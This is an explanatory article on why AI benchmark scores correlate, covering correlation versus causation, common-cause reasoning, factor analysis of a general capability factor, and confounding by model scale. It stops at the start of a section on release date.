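# Why one AI capability predicts another: correlation, causation and shared representations in evaluation proxies

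## What a correlation between two model scores says and does not say

Developers and outside testers find out what an AI model can do by running it on benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, such as several hundred mathematics problems with known solutions. People use the score to estimate a capability, meaning how well the model does some kind of work in general. But a model whose training data contained the answers will score well even if it can't do mathematics.

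Some capabilities are too expensive, slow or dangerous to measure directly, so evaluators measure something else instead. This substitute measurement is called an evaluation proxy, and the capability or outcome it stands for is the target. In 2024, a common target for chat models was Chatbot Arena, a website where members of the public put a question to two unnamed models and voted for the better answer. The votes were converted into ratings. Developers could not run live votes on every draft of a model, so many used AlpacaEval, in which an AI judge compares a model's answers to 805 fixed instructions with a baseline model's answers and produces a win rate. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi et al., 2024) describes AlpacaEval as a low-cost approximation to the Arena. The two rankings correlated at 0.94 over 38 models.

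A correlation between two model scores is calculated from a table with a row for each model and a column for each test. *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning* (Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues, 2025) uses 4,576 rows and six columns from a public leaderboard. Correlating two columns compares finished models that different teams built in different ways. It does not measure what happens when someone changes a single model. The rows are also not independent of each other. In that table, 332 models descended from one base model, Qwen2.5-14B, which other developers had trained further.

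Researchers use three coefficients, all running from −1 to 1. Pearson's *r* measures how closely the points lie along a straight line (the covariance of the two scores divided by the product of their standard deviations). Spearman's *ρ* is Pearson's *r* computed on ranks, so only the order of the models matters. Kendall's *τ* is the share of model pairs that two tests put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. If there are no ties, a *τ* of 0.8 means that the tests put nine pairs in ten in the same order. These coefficients can give different results on the same data. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) correlated models' scores from an AI judge with the average length of their answers and got 0.364 by Pearson and 0.125 by Spearman.

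### Three claims

Suppose tests A and B correlate strongly across models. People draw three conclusions from this and often slide from one to the next:

1. The predictive claim: knowing a model's score on A helps to predict its score on B.
2. The shared-cause claim: A and B go together because the same thing lies behind both.
3. The causal claim: raising A would raise B.

The correlation is direct evidence for the predictive claim, at least for models like those in the sample. The shared-cause and causal claims are about how the scores came about, and AlpacaEval is a good example of how much explaining scores differs from predicting them.

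Dubois and colleagues added one line to the prompt, telling models to "Answer with as much detail as possible." The baseline, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, scores 50.0% against itself by construction. With the extra line it scored 64.3%, and with an instruction to be concise, 22.9%. Anthropic's Claude 2.1 went from 15.7% to 24.4%, enough to pass the ordinary GPT-4, which stood at 23.6%. No model had learned anything in between. Anyone who read the 0.94 as support for the causal claim would have to expect these models to climb the Arena as well, and there is little reason to. Human voters like long answers too, so a rating might have moved somewhat. But when Dubois and colleagues used regression to take length out of the AlpacaEval score, its correlation with the Arena rose to 0.98, which suggests that the AI judge rewarded length more than the voters did. (The improvement is not statistically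 firm: the bootstrap p-value was 0.07.)

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) gives a clearer example. Students' grades had been a decent guide to their learning, but when a teacher changes the grades, they go up and learning stays the same.

It is easy to find published evaluations that infer shared skills from correlated scores. *Estonian Native Large Language Model Benchmark* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.98 between a test of word inflection and a test of word definitions, and takes this as a sign that the two assess "highly overlapping linguistic capabilities". That may be right, but the same correlation could appear if some models had been trained on more Estonian text and did better at everything in the language, even if the two tests require different skills. The paper also attributes the weak correlations of its news-summary test to the scoring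 method, but apparently does not consider whether a measurement fault could explain the strong ones.

*UniDial-EvalKit* (2026), a toolkit for testing conversational skills, interprets negative correlations between rephrasing and reasoning tests as a sign that strength in one skill "does not necessarily transfer" to another. Transfer is a change in one ability caused by training aimed at another. Scores from finished models don't show how abilities changed during training, so they are weak evidence for or against transfer. The thesis *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) is more careful. It describes capabilities as "causing" benchmark scores, but lists that causal reading among its limitations.

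### Where an association can come from

Causal diagrams distinguish these possibilities. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018), a diagram has a node for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. Leaving out an arrow means claiming that there is no direct influence. Jin and colleagues draw a diagram for language models with arrows from the base model to several capabilities, and from those capabilities to benchmark scores. In their diagram, an arrow from capability A to capability B means that intervening on A can affect B through the model's internal workings.

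An association between A and B can arise in six ways.

| Source | Arrows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A causes B | A → B | A model that follows instructions better keeps to the required answer format and so gets more mathematics problems right |
| B causes A | B → A | Practice at mathematics makes a model better at following instructions with many steps |
| Common cause | A ← C → B | More computing power in training improves both |
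| Selection on a common effect | A → S ← B, with S held fixed | A leaderboard lists only models that do well on A or on B |
| Shared measurement artefact | score A ← J → score B | The same AI judge favours long answers on both tests |
| Chance | none | Two columns happen to line up in a small sample |

Only an arrow from A to B makes B move when someone changes A and nothing else.

Selection is the least intuitive entry. Suppose half of all models are good at coding and, independently, half are good at mathematics, and developers release only models that are good at one or the other. Among released models, half of the good coders are good at mathematics, but all of the bad coders are, because otherwise they would not have been released. The two skills are therefore negatively correlated among released models. The node S, where two arrows meet, is a collider, and looking only at cases with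 a given value of a collider can make things correlated even when they have no causal connection.

A measurement artefact is a common cause that affects both scores directly, not through the capabilities they are meant to measure. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) discusses a possible example. Two measures of AI progress both show a speed-up in 2024: an index that the research group Epoch AI computes from many benchmarks, and the evaluator METR's "time horizon", the length of task a model can complete. The paper points out that people design benchmarks to separate the models of the day, so both speed-ups may reflect this shared practice rather than corroborate each other.

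When judging whether a correlation arose by chance, the number of comparisons matters as much as the number of models. In a suite with 78 pairs of tasks, about four pairs would show a statistically significant correlation at the usual 5% threshold even if no two tasks were related.

### Reichenbach's principle

Hans Reichenbach gave the classic rule for inferring cause from correlation in *The Direction of Time* (1956). Hofer-Szabó's *The Reichenbachian Common Cause* quotes the original wording, "If an improbable coincidence has occurred, there must exist a common cause". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach’s Common Cause Principle* (2020) states it more exactly. If events A and B are positively correlated, so that p(A and B) is greater than p(A) × p(B), and neither causes the other, then they have a common cause C. The correlation disappears once C is given: p(A and B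 | C) = p(A | C) × p(B | C), and likewise when C is absent. Reichenbach said that C "screens off" A from B.

Reichenbach's example is a travelling theatre troupe whose two leads eat at the same restaurants. In the encyclopedia's numbers, the food is bad one night in ten. Each actor falls ill with probability 0.8 on a bad night and 0.1 on other nights. Each is therefore ill on 17% of nights, and both are ill on 7.3%, compared with 2.9% if their illnesses were unrelated. On bad nights alone, both are ill 64% of the time, which is 0.8 × 0.8, the rate expected if the illnesses were unrelated on those nights. The principle explains the general pattern but doesn't establish the cause on any given night, since the chance that the food was bad when both actors are ill is about 88%.

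*Benchmarking Multilingual Document Understanding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) compared 45 models and found an average correlation between tasks of 0.66. This fell to 0.09 with each model's general ability, measured as its average score on the remaining tasks, held fixed. That is roughly what screening off looks like, and it fits the idea of a general factor, a single statistical dimension behind many scores. But an average score is an effect of whatever made the model good, so the result doesn't show whether the common cause was size, data or something else.

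The common cause principle has limits that matter for benchmarks. The philosopher Elliott Sober observed that sea levels in Venice and bread prices in London have both risen for centuries, so they correlate year by year with no apparent common cause. One reply is that the principle does not apply to successive years because they are not independent draws from a stable distribution. Successive generations of AI models are not independent draws either. The principle also requires A and B to be distinct events. A dart that lands in a small circle has also landed in the larger circle around it, and no cause explains that correlation. Two benchmarks that share questions overlap in the same way, as do a benchmark and an index that includes it.

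### Observing a value and setting it

Observing that a model has a high score on A is different from intervening to give it a high score. The computer scientist Judea Pearl created a notation for this difference. P(B | A = a) is the probability of B among cases where A equals a, while P(B | do(A = a)) is the probability of B when someone sets A to a. On the diagram, setting A removes every arrow that points into A and leaves the other arrows unchanged.

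The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Cheryl, who has a potassium deficiency on one day in five. The deficiency makes her eat bananas and gives her migraines, each with a 90% chance; on other days, each has a 10% chance. Eating bananas has no effect on her migraines. Yet her chance of a migraine is about 65% on days when she eats one and 12% on days when she doesn't. If she instead decides whether to eat one independently of the deficiency, the chance is 26% either way.

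Suppose a fifth of models come from a strong base model. Each of these has a 0.9 chance of passing test A and an independent 0.9 chance of passing test B. For the other models, both chances are 0.1. Models that pass A then pass B 65% of the time, and models that fail A pass B 12% of the time, so A is a useful proxy for B. But if a developer picks a model at random and gives it the answers to A, it passes A while its chance of passing B stays at 26%, the average across all models.

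Even a perfect correlation between two scores does not show that changing one would change the other. *A cubical formalisation of topos causal models* (2026) gives an example in which X and Y both copy a hidden cause U, which equals 1 with probability p. If we observe that X = 1, we can be certain that Y = 1, but if we set X to 1 ourselves, the probability that Y = 1 is still p.

Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, places questions about seeing and questions about doing on separate levels, and holds that passive observation alone cannot answer the second kind, "regardless of how big the data". Adding models to a leaderboard therefore makes the predictive claim more precise without strengthening the causal claim. Observational data can help answer causal questions when combined with causal assumptions, but Pearl (2009),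 in *Causal inference in statistics*, insists that at least one assumption behind any causal conclusion is untestable in observational studies.

### Confounder or mechanism

A confounder is a factor that influences two measurements and so makes them correlate even if neither affects the other. A shared representation is internal information or machinery that a model uses for two tasks, such as a way of tracking quantities for both word problems and spreadsheets. Whether a shared representation counts as a confounder depends on the claim under discussion, and people who argue about proxies often have different claims in mind.

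Training is at the top of the diagram, with an arrow down to the shared representation. Two arrows run down from the representation, one to ability A and one to ability B, but no arrow connects A and B. Each ability's score is below it.

Whether a researcher should control for a shared representation depends on the claim being tested. If the claim is that ability A causes ability B, the representation is a confounder because it affects both abilities and so produces a correlation between them. The researcher has to hold it fixed before concluding that A affects B. But if the claim is that both abilities depend on the same representation, that representation is the mechanism being studied. Holding it fixed would make the correlation vanish, and the researcher might wrongly conclude that the abilities were unrelated.

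The representation is also a mediator, an intermediate step that carries an effect, on the path from training to ability B. *Facing the Challenges of Developing Fair Risk Scoring Models* explains that adjusting for a common cause blocks a misleading path, while adjusting for a mediator masks a real effect. Statistics cannot distinguish the two. Pearl notes that any intermediate variable on a causal path meets the usual statistical definition of a confounder. Dubois and colleagues call answer length a confounder in one passage and a mediator in others.

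The diagram also shows that the claim "raising A would raise B" is vague, because people can raise A at different points. Leaking the answers raises only score A. Drilling the model on a trick peculiar to A's tasks raises ability A but not ability B. Training on A's tasks raises both abilities if it improves the shared representation, even though no arrow runs from A to B. Manheim and Garrabrant describe the same thing in a classroom with two correlated tests. If a teacher trains general test-taking skill, which is a cause of both scores, the correlation between the tests is likely to fall, because one of the things that made students differ on both has changed. The claim can therefore be true of one way of raising A and false of another, so anyone who makes it has to say which way they mean.

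Scores cannot establish that the representation in the middle of the diagram exists. As Sion (2026) puts it in *Before the Choice*, a correct choice does not uniquely determine the process behind it. Two models with identical results may have reached them through different internal processes. The representation remains a hypothesis until someone intervenes on the model's training or internals.

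## How strongly capabilities predict one another, and what a general factor is

Scores can't reveal what connects two abilities inside a model, but they do show how closely the abilities go together. Across released models, most of them go together closely. Epoch AI took 17 benchmarks in mathematics, coding, reasoning and other areas and calculated Spearman's rank correlation for every pair. The median was 0.73. It was 0.79 for pairs in the same area and 0.68 for pairs in different areas, so a coding test predicts a model's rank in mathematics nearly as well as it predicts its rank on another coding test. (Epoch's notes on its method give the number of benchmarks as 15 and swap the last two figures.)

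The individual correlations are unreliable because some pairs of benchmarks have only five models in common. Two random rankings of five models will correlate at 0.7 or higher about one time in nine. A median over more than a hundred pairs is more reliable, though the same models recur throughout. Epoch also warns that differences in computing power and release date raise the correlations.

Psychologists call it a positive manifold when all the correlations in a set of tests are positive. Charles Spearman described this pattern in human test scores in 1904 and proposed that a single general intelligence, which he called *g*, caused it. In people, two tests of mental ability correlate at 0.45 to 0.50 on average, according to *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024). The paper reports an average of 0.73 across 591 language models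 and 12 tests, with no pair below 0.35. Part of the difference probably comes from the length of the tests. Models don't tire, so they can answer thousands of questions, and longer tests give less noisy scores. Among the six shortest tests, the average was 0.63.

### What principal component and factor analysis compute

Seventeen benchmarks have 136 correlations between them, and researchers want a shorter description. Many use principal component analysis, which works as follows:

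1. Rescale each benchmark so that its scores have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. With *k* benchmarks there are then *k* units of variance in all.
2. Give each benchmark a weight, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1, and add up each model's weighted scores.
3. Find the weights that make this sum vary as much as possible from model to model. The resulting sum is the first component. Its variance divided by *k* is the share of the variance it "explains".
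4. Repeat the search for a second component that is uncorrelated with the first, then a third, and so on.

To get the variance in step 3, we multiply the two weights by the correlation *rᵢⱼ* for every ordered pair of benchmarks *i* and *j* (including each benchmark with itself), then add up the results. The best weights are the eigenvector of the correlation matrix with the largest eigenvalue, and that eigenvalue is the component's variance.

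For two tests that correlate positively at *r*, the best weights are equal and the first component's share is (1 + *r*)/2. The share is 87% when *r* is 0.73 and still 50% when the tests are unrelated, so a percentage means little without the number of tests. To allow for this, researchers use parallel analysis. They shuffle each column of scores or generate random data of the same shape, compute the components again, and keep only the real components that are larger than the random ones.

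Factor analysis begins with an assumption about how the scores arise. In the simplest version, each score is a loading times a general factor, plus a part unique to that test:

score on test *i* = *lᵢ* × *g* + *uᵢ*

If the unique parts are unrelated, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings, so loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 imply a correlation of 0.72. The software finds the loadings whose products come closest to the observed correlations. In a note to *g, a Statistical Myth* (2007), the statistician Cosma Shalizi explains that principal components reconstruct the scores themselves, whereas factor analysis is meant to describe only the correlations between them.

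### One large component, and what is left over

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies the first method to benchmarks created since 2023. The first component accounts for about half of the variance and has a positive weight on every benchmark. The weights are fairly even, and the twelve that Epoch lists range from 0.30 for GPQA Diamond, which contains PhD-level science questions, to 0.19 for the hardest tier of the FrontierMath mathematics benchmark. Many models had missing scores, and Epoch estimated these from the five most similar models, which may have made the benchmarks look somewhat more alike than they are.

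Epoch's second component, which it nicknamed "Claudiness", is much smaller than the first and only borderline significant. It has positive weights on benchmarks where models operate computers or do office work, and negative weights on benchmarks of vision and very hard mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five that scored lowest were all OpenAI models.

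Other researchers have found larger general factors. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) reports a factor analysis of 156 models on ten benchmarks, using data from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. One factor explained 75% of the variance, and every loading was above 0.76, which implies a correlation of at least 0.58 between any two of the benchmarks. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports a factor that explained 90% of the variance in five benchmarks, but only 19 models had scores on all five.

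*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) had already found that one component explained nearly 80% of the variance among 77 base models, and three explained about 97%.

| Study | Models | Tests | Method | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | Factor analysis | 66% |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 | Principal components | nearly 80% |
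| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | Factor analysis | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | Principal components | 90% |
| Epoch AI | those with 8 or more scores | benchmarks from 2023 on | Principal components | about 50% |

These percentages are not directly comparable because they depend on the statistical method and the choice of tests. Ilić and Gignac report that their factor explains 66% of the variance in 12 tests. Those tests correlate at 0.73 on average, so a first principal component would explain at least 75% of the variance in the same data. Nine of the 12 tests came from MMLU, a single collection of multiple-choice questions, and tests this similar are likely to correlate strongly. Epoch's benchmarks range from science questions to computer games, and its first component explains the smallest share of variance in the table.

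Krakauer's "fall" refers to the share of variance explained by the first component, which fell while scores kept rising. Among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, the first component explained 92% of the variance on the five benchmarks. Among models released from April to September 2024, it explained 77%, although the average score had risen from 59% to 80%. Among models released after that, the share dropped further, to 64%, on a set of four benchmarks. Krakauer's explanation is that developers had all been training larger models on more data, and then began to specialise.

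The evidence for this is thin. The 92% and 77% each come from seven models, and the 64% comes from four. With seven models and five benchmarks, even shuffled scores give a first component above 58% about one time in twenty. Using parallel analysis, Krakauer found no significant second factor in any period with enough models to test. Another possible explanation is that scores bunch together as models approach full marks on a benchmark, and correlations tend to shrink when the range of scores does. In Shalizi's simulated data, two variables correlated at 0.24 in the full sample but at 0.02 among the cases that scored highest on one of them.

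The positive manifold itself is on firmer ground in Krakauer's data. All 28 correlations among eight benchmarks were positive, with an average of 0.82. (One sentence in the paper attributes the 28 pairs to six benchmarks, but six make only 15.)

### Measures that do not follow the ranking

Some scores correlate only weakly with models' general ranking. In Krakauer's data, a coding benchmark called HumanEval correlated at only 0.04 with MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models Raven's matrices, a test in which the test-taker picks the picture that completes a pattern. Scores on the picture version correlated at 0.09 with the models' average on 11 standard benchmarks. They correlated at 0.87 with ARC-AGI 2, another test of abstract visual puzzles, but only six models had taken both. With so few models, all of these figures are rough.

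In a more recent example, general capability would have been a poor guide to how often leading models guessed. Artificial Analysis takes the questions a model fails to answer correctly and calculates how often it gave a wrong answer instead of admitting that it didn't know. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026) put this rate at 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (2026) gave late-October figures of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. The rate leaves out the questions a model gets right, so knowing more facts does not automatically improve it.

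The positive manifold is therefore a finding about the tests usually included in these tables, most of which reward correct answers to difficult problems. An evaluator who wants a proxy for something else, such as how readily a model admits ignorance, can't assume that it will also correlate positively with these tests.

### Why a general factor restates the correlations

When all the correlations in a table are positive, the first component must have all-positive weights. A large first component therefore does not by itself show what causes the scores.

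Suppose the best weights included some positive and some negative ones. A pair of benchmarks with opposite signs would then subtract from the component's variance, because the product of their weights is negative and their correlation is positive. Making all the weights positive would turn each of those subtractions into an addition and leave the other terms unchanged. The variance would go up, so the original weights can't have been the best. A weight of zero is impossible for a similar reason: giving that benchmark a small positive weight would increase the variance. (Flipping every sign at once changes nothing, so "all negative" is the same solution written differently.)

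Shalizi bases his critique of *g* on the general form of this result, the Frobenius–Perron theorem. In his view, a general factor adds nothing to the observation that the tests correlate positively. The theorem doesn't determine how large the factor will be, so he also generated random tables of positive correlations between five imaginary tests. On average, a single factor described 47% of the variance, although he had built no common cause into the numbers.

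If the first component has only positive weights, every later component must have both positive and negative weights to be uncorrelated with the first. The second component will therefore always look like a trade-off. The Claude models' high "Claudiness" means that they were worse at hard mathematics than their general level would suggest, but they could still have been better at it than most other models.

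Krakauer removed the first component from the five-benchmark data and found that seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. Krakauer interprets such negative correlations as signs that progress in one skill comes at the expense of another. But the first component's weights were nearly equal, so removing it makes each model's five leftover scores add up to roughly zero, and if one is above zero, the others must be below it on balance. For five leftovers of similar size, this alone gives an average correlation of about −0.25. It does not determine which pairs stay positive, however, so the remaining correlation of 0.59 between competition mathematics and PhD-level science may be meaningful.

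The blog post *Is Psychometric g a Myth?*, a reply to Shalizi from a defender of *g*, accepts the theorem but disputes his separate claim that intelligence tests correlate because their designers choose tests that do. Some designers tried to avoid a general factor and got one anyway. For instance, people who considered *g* a statistical artefact designed the 1989 edition of the Woodcock-Johnson battery, yet all 29 of its tests correlate positively. In another study, one group of people took 42 tests from three separate batteries, and all 861 correlations between the tests were positive.

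The general factor adds no evidence beyond the correlations, but the correlations are real and something must produce them. Psychologists have argued for more than a century about what that is, and three of their answers also apply to language models.

### Thomson: many small elements

The psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed in *A Hierarchy without a General Factor* (1916) that a general factor can appear when no general ability exists. In his model, the mind contains many independent elements, and each test uses a random sample of them. A person's score on a test is the sum of their strengths on the elements it uses.

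Suppose there are 1,000 uncorrelated elements, each with a variance of 1, and each test uses each element with probability one half. A test then uses about 500 elements, so its variance is about 500. Two tests share about 250 elements, so their covariance is about 250 and their correlation is about 250/500, or 0.5. More generally, *A Gaggle of g's* (Tredoux, 2025) shows that two tests using fractions *p₁* and *p₂* of the elements correlate at about √(*p₁p₂*).

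With ten such tests, every pair correlates at about 0.5, so the best weights are equal. The ten tests contribute 10 units of variance and the 90 ordered pairs contribute 0.5 each, for a total of 55. Each squared weight is a tenth, so the first component's variance is 55 divided by 10, or 5.5. That is 55% of the total variance of 10, while each of the other nine components accounts for 5%. An analyst would see one dominant factor, but only about one of the 1,000 elements is used by all ten tests.

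Shalizi simulated a less regular version with 11 tests and 2,766 independent abilities. One factor described 48% of the variance, which was by chance well above the average of 29% over a thousand repetitions, and the data passed a standard test of whether a single factor is enough. The economics blog Noahpinion (2013) makes the same point with only two uncorrelated abilities. If nearly every test uses both, nearly every correlation is positive, and it would take several "pure" tests of each ability to tell the two apart. Most AI benchmarks are far from pure. For example, a coding benchmark also tests reading, arithmetic and following instructions.

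In Thomson's model, tests correlate because they use some of the same elements, but there is no one thing that all tasks share. The model also implies that practice on one test can raise the score on another without any general ability. If practice strengthened all 500 elements behind test A by the same amount, the score on test B would rise half as much as the score on A, because B uses half of those elements.

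Tredoux objects that Thomson's pool of elements is "general intelligence sliced and diced into pieces", because any element can contribute to any test. The dispute is partly about what "general" means. The pool is general in the sense that it is available to every task, but it is not a single quantity that rises or falls as a whole, because its elements vary independently.

There are empirical objections too. van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues (2006), in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, list three from the psychologists Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck:

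- Some very narrow tests have high loadings on the general factor, although they should use few elements.
- Repeating digits forwards and repeating them backwards seem to need much the same elements, yet they correlate only modestly, while some tests with little in common correlate strongly.
- Brain damage can destroy one ability and leave others intact, although damage to shared elements should impair all the abilities that use them.

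The last objection is the most useful for studying language models, since researchers can deliberately disable parts of a network and see what fails. Shalizi doesn't believe that Thomson's model describes how people think either. He says the general factor it produces is too clean, because its scores easily pass statistical tests for a single factor that real intelligence test scores fail. He uses the model as a counterexample, so it only has to be possible.

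### Mutualism: abilities that help one another grow

Van der Maas and colleagues proposed that abilities start out unrelated and become correlated because they support one another during development. For example, a better short-term memory makes it easier to learn good strategies, and those strategies make better use of memory. They compare this to a lake in which water quality, plants and fish all improve one another. Lakes that are good in one of these respects tend to be good in the others, even though no single hidden quantity causes all of them.

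They borrowed an equation from ecology:

d*xᵢ*/d*t* = *aᵢxᵢ*(1 − *xᵢ*/*Kᵢ*) + *aᵢ* Σⱼ *Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ*/*Kᵢ*

Here *xᵢ* is the level of ability *i*, *aᵢ* is how quickly it grows, and *Kᵢ* is the ceiling it would reach on its own. The first term describes growth that slows as the ability nears that ceiling. The second adds the help from every other ability *j*, where *Mᵢⱼ* is the strength of that help. Growth stops when *xᵢ* = *Kᵢ* + Σⱼ *Mᵢⱼxⱼ*, so each ability ends at its own ceiling plus what it gained from the others.

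In a simple model, two abilities each add half of their own level to the other. Each has a ceiling, the level it would reach alone. If both ceilings are 10, both abilities end at 20. Raising the first ceiling to 13 brings the first ability to 24 and the second to 22, although the second ceiling has not changed. If the two ceilings vary independently and with equal variance across a population, the final abilities correlate at 0.8. In this model, the correlation arises because each ability directly raises the other.

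Capabilities could also help one another develop while a language model trains. A model that reads better can learn more from a mathematics textbook, and practice with long proofs might help it follow long documents. But scores of finished models only show the result of training, and they would look the same if a common cause had produced them.

### Spearman: a single cause

Spearman's theory makes the strongest prediction of the three. If each score is the sum of a general factor, a factor specific to that test and noise, then the tests should be uncorrelated once the general factor is held fixed. If *r₁₃* is the correlation between tests 1 and 3, and so on, then for any four tests *r₁₃* × *r₂₄* must equal *r₁₄* × *r₂₃*, apart from sampling error. Spearman checked such equations across his tables, and they roughly held in his early data.

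They did not hold in larger and more varied sets of tests, and Shalizi considers the original theory refuted. Later psychologists kept *g* but placed narrower factors beneath it, such as verbal or spatial ability. Ilić and Gignac made a similar but smaller change for language models. A single factor fitted the test scores badly, and they got an acceptable fit only after adding a second factor for knowledge and reading, plus three extra links between pairs of similar tests.

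A modern defender of *g* would rely on evidence other than these equations. *Is Psychometric g a Myth?* argues, for example, that different test batteries lead to the same *g*. In the study with 42 tests, the general factors from the three batteries were statistically indistinguishable. This is impressive, but Thomson's model can match it. If two batteries each contain ten tests, each using a random half of the same pool of elements, the total scores on the two batteries correlate at 0.91, because both totals are close to a sum over the entire pool.

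Evidence that doesn't come from correlations is harder to dismiss. The same post cites a meta-analysis in which people who retook intelligence tests improved least on the tests with the highest *g* loadings, and another in which memory training improved the trained skills but not other abilities. If practice had strengthened elements that many tests share, other scores should have risen too. Jensen's analogy was two electric motors powered by one battery, which both slow down as the battery runs low, although breaking one motor doesn't affect the other.

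For people, the case for a single cause depends on what happens when someone practises or suffers an injury. That evidence doesn't apply to language models, which learn in a different way. Factor analysis does apply to them, but it can't establish whether there is a single cause. *Measuring mental capacity*, a comparison of Thomson's and Spearman's models, concludes that the two are "statistically indistinguishable", although they give very different accounts of how the brain works. Shalizi's notes on *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* (2010) reach the same conclusion about correlations. He suggests, only as an idea for someone to work on, that the shape of the data might distinguish the models, because a few factors would confine the noise-free scores to a flat surface and Thomson's many abilities would not. This would also require separating noise from abilities specific to one test,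 which scatter the scores off the surface too.

### Epoch's deep and contingent worlds

Epoch AI's version of this dispute fits the AI industry better because it includes the developers. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated. Developers can only improve a model by raising that ability, which makes the model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, there are many separate abilities and each needs its own work. Developers work on all of them because customers want models that can do many things.

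AI has at times resembled each. AlphaGo played Go better than any human but could do nothing else. Early large language models learned to predict ordinary web text and began to beat specialised systems at one language task after another.

Epoch argues that benchmark scores look roughly the same in the deep and contingent worlds. For the contingent world, suppose that ten abilities have nothing in common inside the model, but a developer with more money and staff spends more on all ten. If differences in spending account for half of the variance in each ability, and the rest is independent, every pair of abilities correlates at 0.5. The first component then accounts for 55% of the variance, as in Thomson's example, and reflects a real common cause, the developer's budget. The share would be the same in the deep world if the single ability accounted for half of the variance on each test.

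The two worlds differ in how work on one ability affects another. In the deep world, a developer who made a model better at coding by raising the underlying ability would also make it better at mathematics. In the contingent world, improving coding would leave the mathematics score unchanged until someone worked on mathematics too, so a coding benchmark would be a good proxy for mathematics only while developers kept investing in both.

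Epoch takes Claudiness as weak evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models did not also become exceptional at advanced mathematics. The component's borderline significance weakens this evidence further. Epoch gives more weight to the large sums that developers spend on specialised training material, such as practice environments for particular industries. That spending is also ambiguous evidence, because the benefits of such material might spread widely.

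Epoch suggests testing models on an unusual task they weren't trained for, to see whether the scores still follow the general ranking. The picture puzzles that Haznitrama and colleagues used may be such a task, and their correlation of 0.09 with the benchmark average would then favour the contingent world. But outsiders don't know what was in the models' training data, so they can't be sure which tests are unusual. Epoch also suspects that benchmarks get more attention when the top models do badly on them, which would make exceptions to the ranking look more common than they are.

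## Scale, release date, lineage and selection as confounders

The deep and contingent worlds differ in what connects abilities inside a model, but the size of a correlation also depends on which models are compared. On the same tests, a sample that mixes tiny models with huge ones, or models from 2019 with models from 2025, will show stronger correlations than a sample of closely matched models.

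### Scale

A model's scale is mainly its number of parameters (the adjustable values inside it), the amount of training data and the computing power used to train it. Larger models trained on more data tend to do better on nearly every test, so scale is the first confounder to check for when two scores correlate.

Suppose we standardize two test scores and model scale to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Each score is 0.9 times scale plus a remainder that is uncorrelated with scale and with the other score's remainder. The two scores then have a correlation of 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81, even though neither ability affects the other.

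The usual way to hold scale fixed is a partial correlation. It is the correlation between what remains of the two scores after a regression of each on scale, and for tests 1 and 2 and scale *s* it equals

*r₁₂·ₛ* = (*r₁₂* − *r₁ₛ* × *r₂ₛ*) / √((1 − *r₁ₛ*²)(1 − *r₂ₛ*²))

Here the numerator is 0.81 − 0.81, so the partial correlation is 0, which is the right answer.

Controlling for scale fully removes its effect only if scale is measured perfectly. Many developers don't publish how much computing power they used, so researchers often use the parameter count, which ignores the amount of training data. Suppose two scores each correlate with true scale at 0.9 and are related only through scale, so they correlate with each other at 0.81. With a perfect measure of scale, their partial correlation would be zero. If the available measure has a reliability of 0.8, meaning that 80% of its variance reflects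 real differences in scale, it correlates with each score at 0.9 × √0.8, or about 0.805, and the partial correlation is (0.81 − 0.648)/(1 − 0.648), or 0.46. Statisticians call this residual confounding. A careless reader would mistake the remaining correlation for evidence of a mechanism that links the two abilities.

The correlation also depends on how much the models vary in scale. If they are closer in size, so that the variance of scale falls from 1 to 0.25, each score's variance falls to 0.81 × 0.25 + 0.19, or 0.3925. The covariance falls to 0.2025 and the correlation to about 0.52. Two evaluators could therefore report correlations of 0.81 and 0.52 for the same pair of tests without either making a mistake.

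Real leaderboards show a strong link with scale, and on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of downloadable models, size is mostly related to what the tests share. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, analysed more than 4,000 models from this leaderboard. They fitted a general factor across six benchmarks and a specific factor for each, then regressed all seven factors on the logarithm of the parameter count. A tenfold increase in parameters was associated with a rise of 1.05 in the general factor and 0.52 in the factor specific to the knowledge test MMLU-Pro. The other five specific factors changed by 0.13 or less.

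Controlling for size does not remove the correlations, though. *BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) examined 4,576 models from the same leaderboard. Scores on MATH (competition mathematics) and MuSR (reasoning about short stories) had a rank correlation of about 0.50. Among the 3,502 models with a known parameter count, the correlation was 0.32 after controlling for size. The remaining correlation could reflect something else that the two tests share, or it could be residual confounding by scale. If scale were the only common cause and parameter count measured it with a reliability of about 0.53, controlling for parameter count would still leave a correlation of 0.32. That reliability is low, but not implausible for a leaderboard that mixes models trained on very different amounts of data.

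### Release date

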